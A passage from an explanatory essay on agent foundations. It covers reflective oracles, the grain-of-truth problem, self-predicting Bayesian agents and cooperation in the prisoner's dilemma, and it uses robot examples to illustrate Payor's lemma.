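Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, allowed self-reference of every kind and looked for answers that would stay consistent. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about questions that may be impossible to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The program names a machine M and a number p, and asks:

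> Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?

The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of returning yes. If a machine might run forever without an output, the oracle divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 1 and 0 in some fixed way.

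The security robot could ask this oracle whether its own chance of patrolling is greater than 0.5, and then patrol only if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, the robot would never patrol, and if it always said no, the robot would always patrol, so both answers would be wrong. The only consistent possibility is that the chance is exactly 0.5 and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

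The same device works for matching pennies. The delivery robot asks whether the sweeper's chance of going north is greater than 0.5. It goes south if the answer is yes and north if it is no. The sweeper asks the same about the delivery robot and goes north if the answer is yes and south if it is no.

1. Suppose the delivery robot's chance of going north is above 0.5. The oracle says yes to the sweeper, which goes north. So the oracle says yes to the delivery robot, which goes south. This is a contradiction.
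2. Suppose its chance is below 0.5. The oracle says no to the sweeper, which goes south. So the oracle says no to the delivery robot, which goes north. This is also a contradiction.
3. Its chance is therefore exactly 0.5, so the oracle must answer its question yes half the time. The oracle may do this only if the sweeper's chance is exactly 0.5 too.

This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Neither robot loses anything by following the coin, because north and south are equally good choices when the other robot is equally likely to be in either place.

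Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. There are many of them, and they can give different answers. If both robots only want to be in different corridors, the delivery robot may go north and the sweeper south under one oracle, and the reverse under another. The robots avoid each other because they consult the same oracle, whose answers determine which equilibrium they reach. Real robots would need a convention or some experience of each other to coordinate like this.

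### The grain-of-truth problem

The robots can use a reflective oracle to predict what programs they already know about will do. A robot that doesn't know the sweeper's program has to learn from the sweeper's behaviour. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learning can work for players who repeat a game, observe each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If each player updates by Bayes's rule and plays its best strategy given its beliefs, the players come to predict each other accurately and to play close to a Nash equilibrium. The main condition is that each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means they assign a probability above zero to how the others really play.

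This condition is hard to meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why with two players who each have a list of strategies the other might use. If the players are the delivery robot and the sweeper, the delivery robot's best strategy given its list may be missing from the sweeper's list. If an engineer adds it, the sweeper's beliefs change, and so may its best strategy, which may then be missing from the delivery robot's list. Adding that strategy can change the delivery robot's best strategy again. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that already contains the best strategies of agents who consider every strategy in the class.

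AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, fails this test because it is too hard to compute for any environment it considers to contain it. Two AIXI agents therefore lie outside each other's hypotheses, and nothing guarantees that they will learn to predict each other.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the problem in their 2016 paper *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Their class consists of the strategies that programs can carry out using a reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best strategies of Bayesian agents with a wide range of initial beliefs about the class, because such an agent can use the oracle to carry out its own reasoning.

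Learning to predict the others is not enough to act well in an unknown environment. Suppose the delivery robot is convinced that the lift will trap it forever, so it always takes the stairs. Everything it observes fits its beliefs, and it never gets the evidence that would correct them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein addressed this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. A robot that did this would eventually try the lift. The researchers proved that such agents come to play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even one they don't know at first.

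No program can compute a reflective oracle. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that gets as close as we like to the oracle's answers, though it doesn't output how close each guess is. Meulemans and colleagues report two further results from 2025. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own strategy, but its inventors hadn't shown that its real strategy was among those it considered. Cole Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to close this gap. Wyeth and Hutter also studied a version without an oracle that predicts its actions and observations together. That agent isn't among its own hypotheses, and it fails to learn some sequences of actions and observations.

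### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, describes an agent that also predicts its actions and observations together, but its hypotheses can include the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a complete account of how the agent and everything around it behave, which assigns a probability to every possible history of actions and observations. The agent updates its credences in these universes after each of its own actions as well as after each observation.

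At every step, the agent averages the predictions of all the universes, weighted by its credence in each. This gives it two sets of probabilities. The self-model gives the probability of each action the agent might take next, given the history so far. The environment model gives the probability of each observation that might follow, given the history and that action. The agent uses only the environment model to plan its best action. The self-model still becomes accurate if the agent initially gave the true universe some credence (the "grain of truth" condition).

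Meulemans and colleagues also describe a simpler planner that uses the self-model. It estimates how well things would go if it took each possible action now and then behaved as the self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The self-model learns from these choices and predicts better ones, which improves the next estimate. Under further assumptions, this planner comes to choose as well as one that plans without limit. The self-model's predictions change the behavior they predict, and this is useful because each change is an improvement by the agent's own estimate.

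Because the agent's actions are evidence about its universe, they can also be evidence about other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does. But suppose the agent has credence c that the other player is an exact copy of itself and will make the same choice, and credence 1 − c that the other player is unrelated and cooperates with probability q:

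- Cooperating is worth 2c + 2q(1 − c).
- Defecting is worth c + (1 + 2q)(1 − c).

The difference is 2c − 1, whatever q is, so the agent cooperates if c is above one half.

In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play this game repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know at first that they are identical. If each starts with credence 0.2 that the other is a copy, both defect, because 0.2 is below one half. Each then sees that the other made the same choice, which is some evidence that they are copies. If m is the initial probability that a randomly chosen strategy would have defected in every round so far, each agent's credence that the other is a copy becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8m). This passes one half when m falls below 0.25. If m is 0.4 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.24 after three, both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on.

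But if the agents initially give a lot of credence to strategies that always defect, m may never fall below 0.25, because constant defection fits the unrelated hypothesis too well. In that case, both agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues count both outcomes as equilibria because the agents choose well given their beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They expect cooperation to be the more natural outcome if agents favour simple hypotheses, because the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents.

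This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. The evidential view has a well-known problem that could also affect the delivery robot. If robots with healthy batteries tend to take the ramp, the robot could choose the ramp because that would be good news about its battery, even though it wouldn't charge the battery. An agent that knows its own state well enough may avoid this error, since it learns nothing new from its choice.

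The results depend on two assumptions. One is the grain of truth. The other is a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history some probability above zero. Without it, the agent couldn't say what would follow an action that it was sure it wouldn't take. An agent can meet the second assumption by giving a little credence to a universe in which everything happens at random. To meet the first, Meulemans and colleagues need an oracle, and they offer a choice of two:

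| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What it answers questions about | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The predictions of the weighted average of all universes |
| May agents start with different credences? | Yes | No |
| How far ahead can agents plan? | Without limit | A fixed number of steps |
| Programs that never finish | The oracle assigns them outputs arbitrarily | They don't affect the predictions |

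In both cases, accuracy is guaranteed only for the history that actually occurs. An agent can keep a false belief about an action forever if it never takes that action, like the robot that avoids the lift.

The design also treats belief less explicitly than the three-rule proposal does. Its self-model predicts what the agent will *do*. The agent's later beliefs appear only inside the hypothetical universes, where they help produce its later actions. Such an agent could foresee that it will act on an old map at noon without an entry of the form "I will believe that door 4 is open".

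### Payor's lemma

Two agents can also reach a good outcome by reasoning about their belief in it, without learning from each other's behaviour. In 2023 Andrew Critch published a short result of this kind, which he named after its discoverer, James Payor. It is a relative of Löb's theorem. As before, □E means that there is a proof of E in some formal theory. Payor's lemma states:

> if the theory proves □(□E → E) → E, then it proves E

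Suppose the two robots have to lift a cabinet that is too heavy for one of them, and E is "both robots lift". Each robot's program makes it lift if there is a proof that "if it is provable that both of us lift, then both of us lift". Both programs have the same condition, so if it holds, both robots lift. That is the assumption of the lemma, and the theory can prove it from a description of the programs. The rest takes five lines:

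1. E → (□E → E). This holds by logic alone.
2. □E → □(□E → E), from line 1 by checking and closure.
3. □E → E, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□E → E), from line 3 by checking.
5. E, from line 4 and the assumption.

So both robots lift. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof requires neither a diagonal sentence nor the introspection condition. It therefore also works for a shared belief operator that satisfies only closure and belief in logical truths. But the robots have to know each other's programs, and a real robot would have to find the proof in the time it has.

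The assumption is true because of how the programs connect the robots' reasoning with their actions, so the robots aren't believing something just because they will believe it. They can't use the lemma to conclude that door 4 is open, because their shared confidence that it is open won't unlock it.

But the proof works equally well for a bad outcome. Let E be "every customer withdraws their savings today", and suppose each customer withdraws on finding a proof that if E is provable, E will happen. Then they all withdraw, by the same five lines, and the bank fails.

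A designer can avoid this by giving agents such a rule only for outcomes they all prefer to what would happen otherwise. A robot can't follow the rule for both lifting and not lifting, because it can't do both at once. But this solution requires someone to write the rule and the agents to agree on what is better. Nobody writes a rule for the identical agents that learn to defect forever. Each predicts the other perfectly, so neither makes an error that would prompt it to reconsider.
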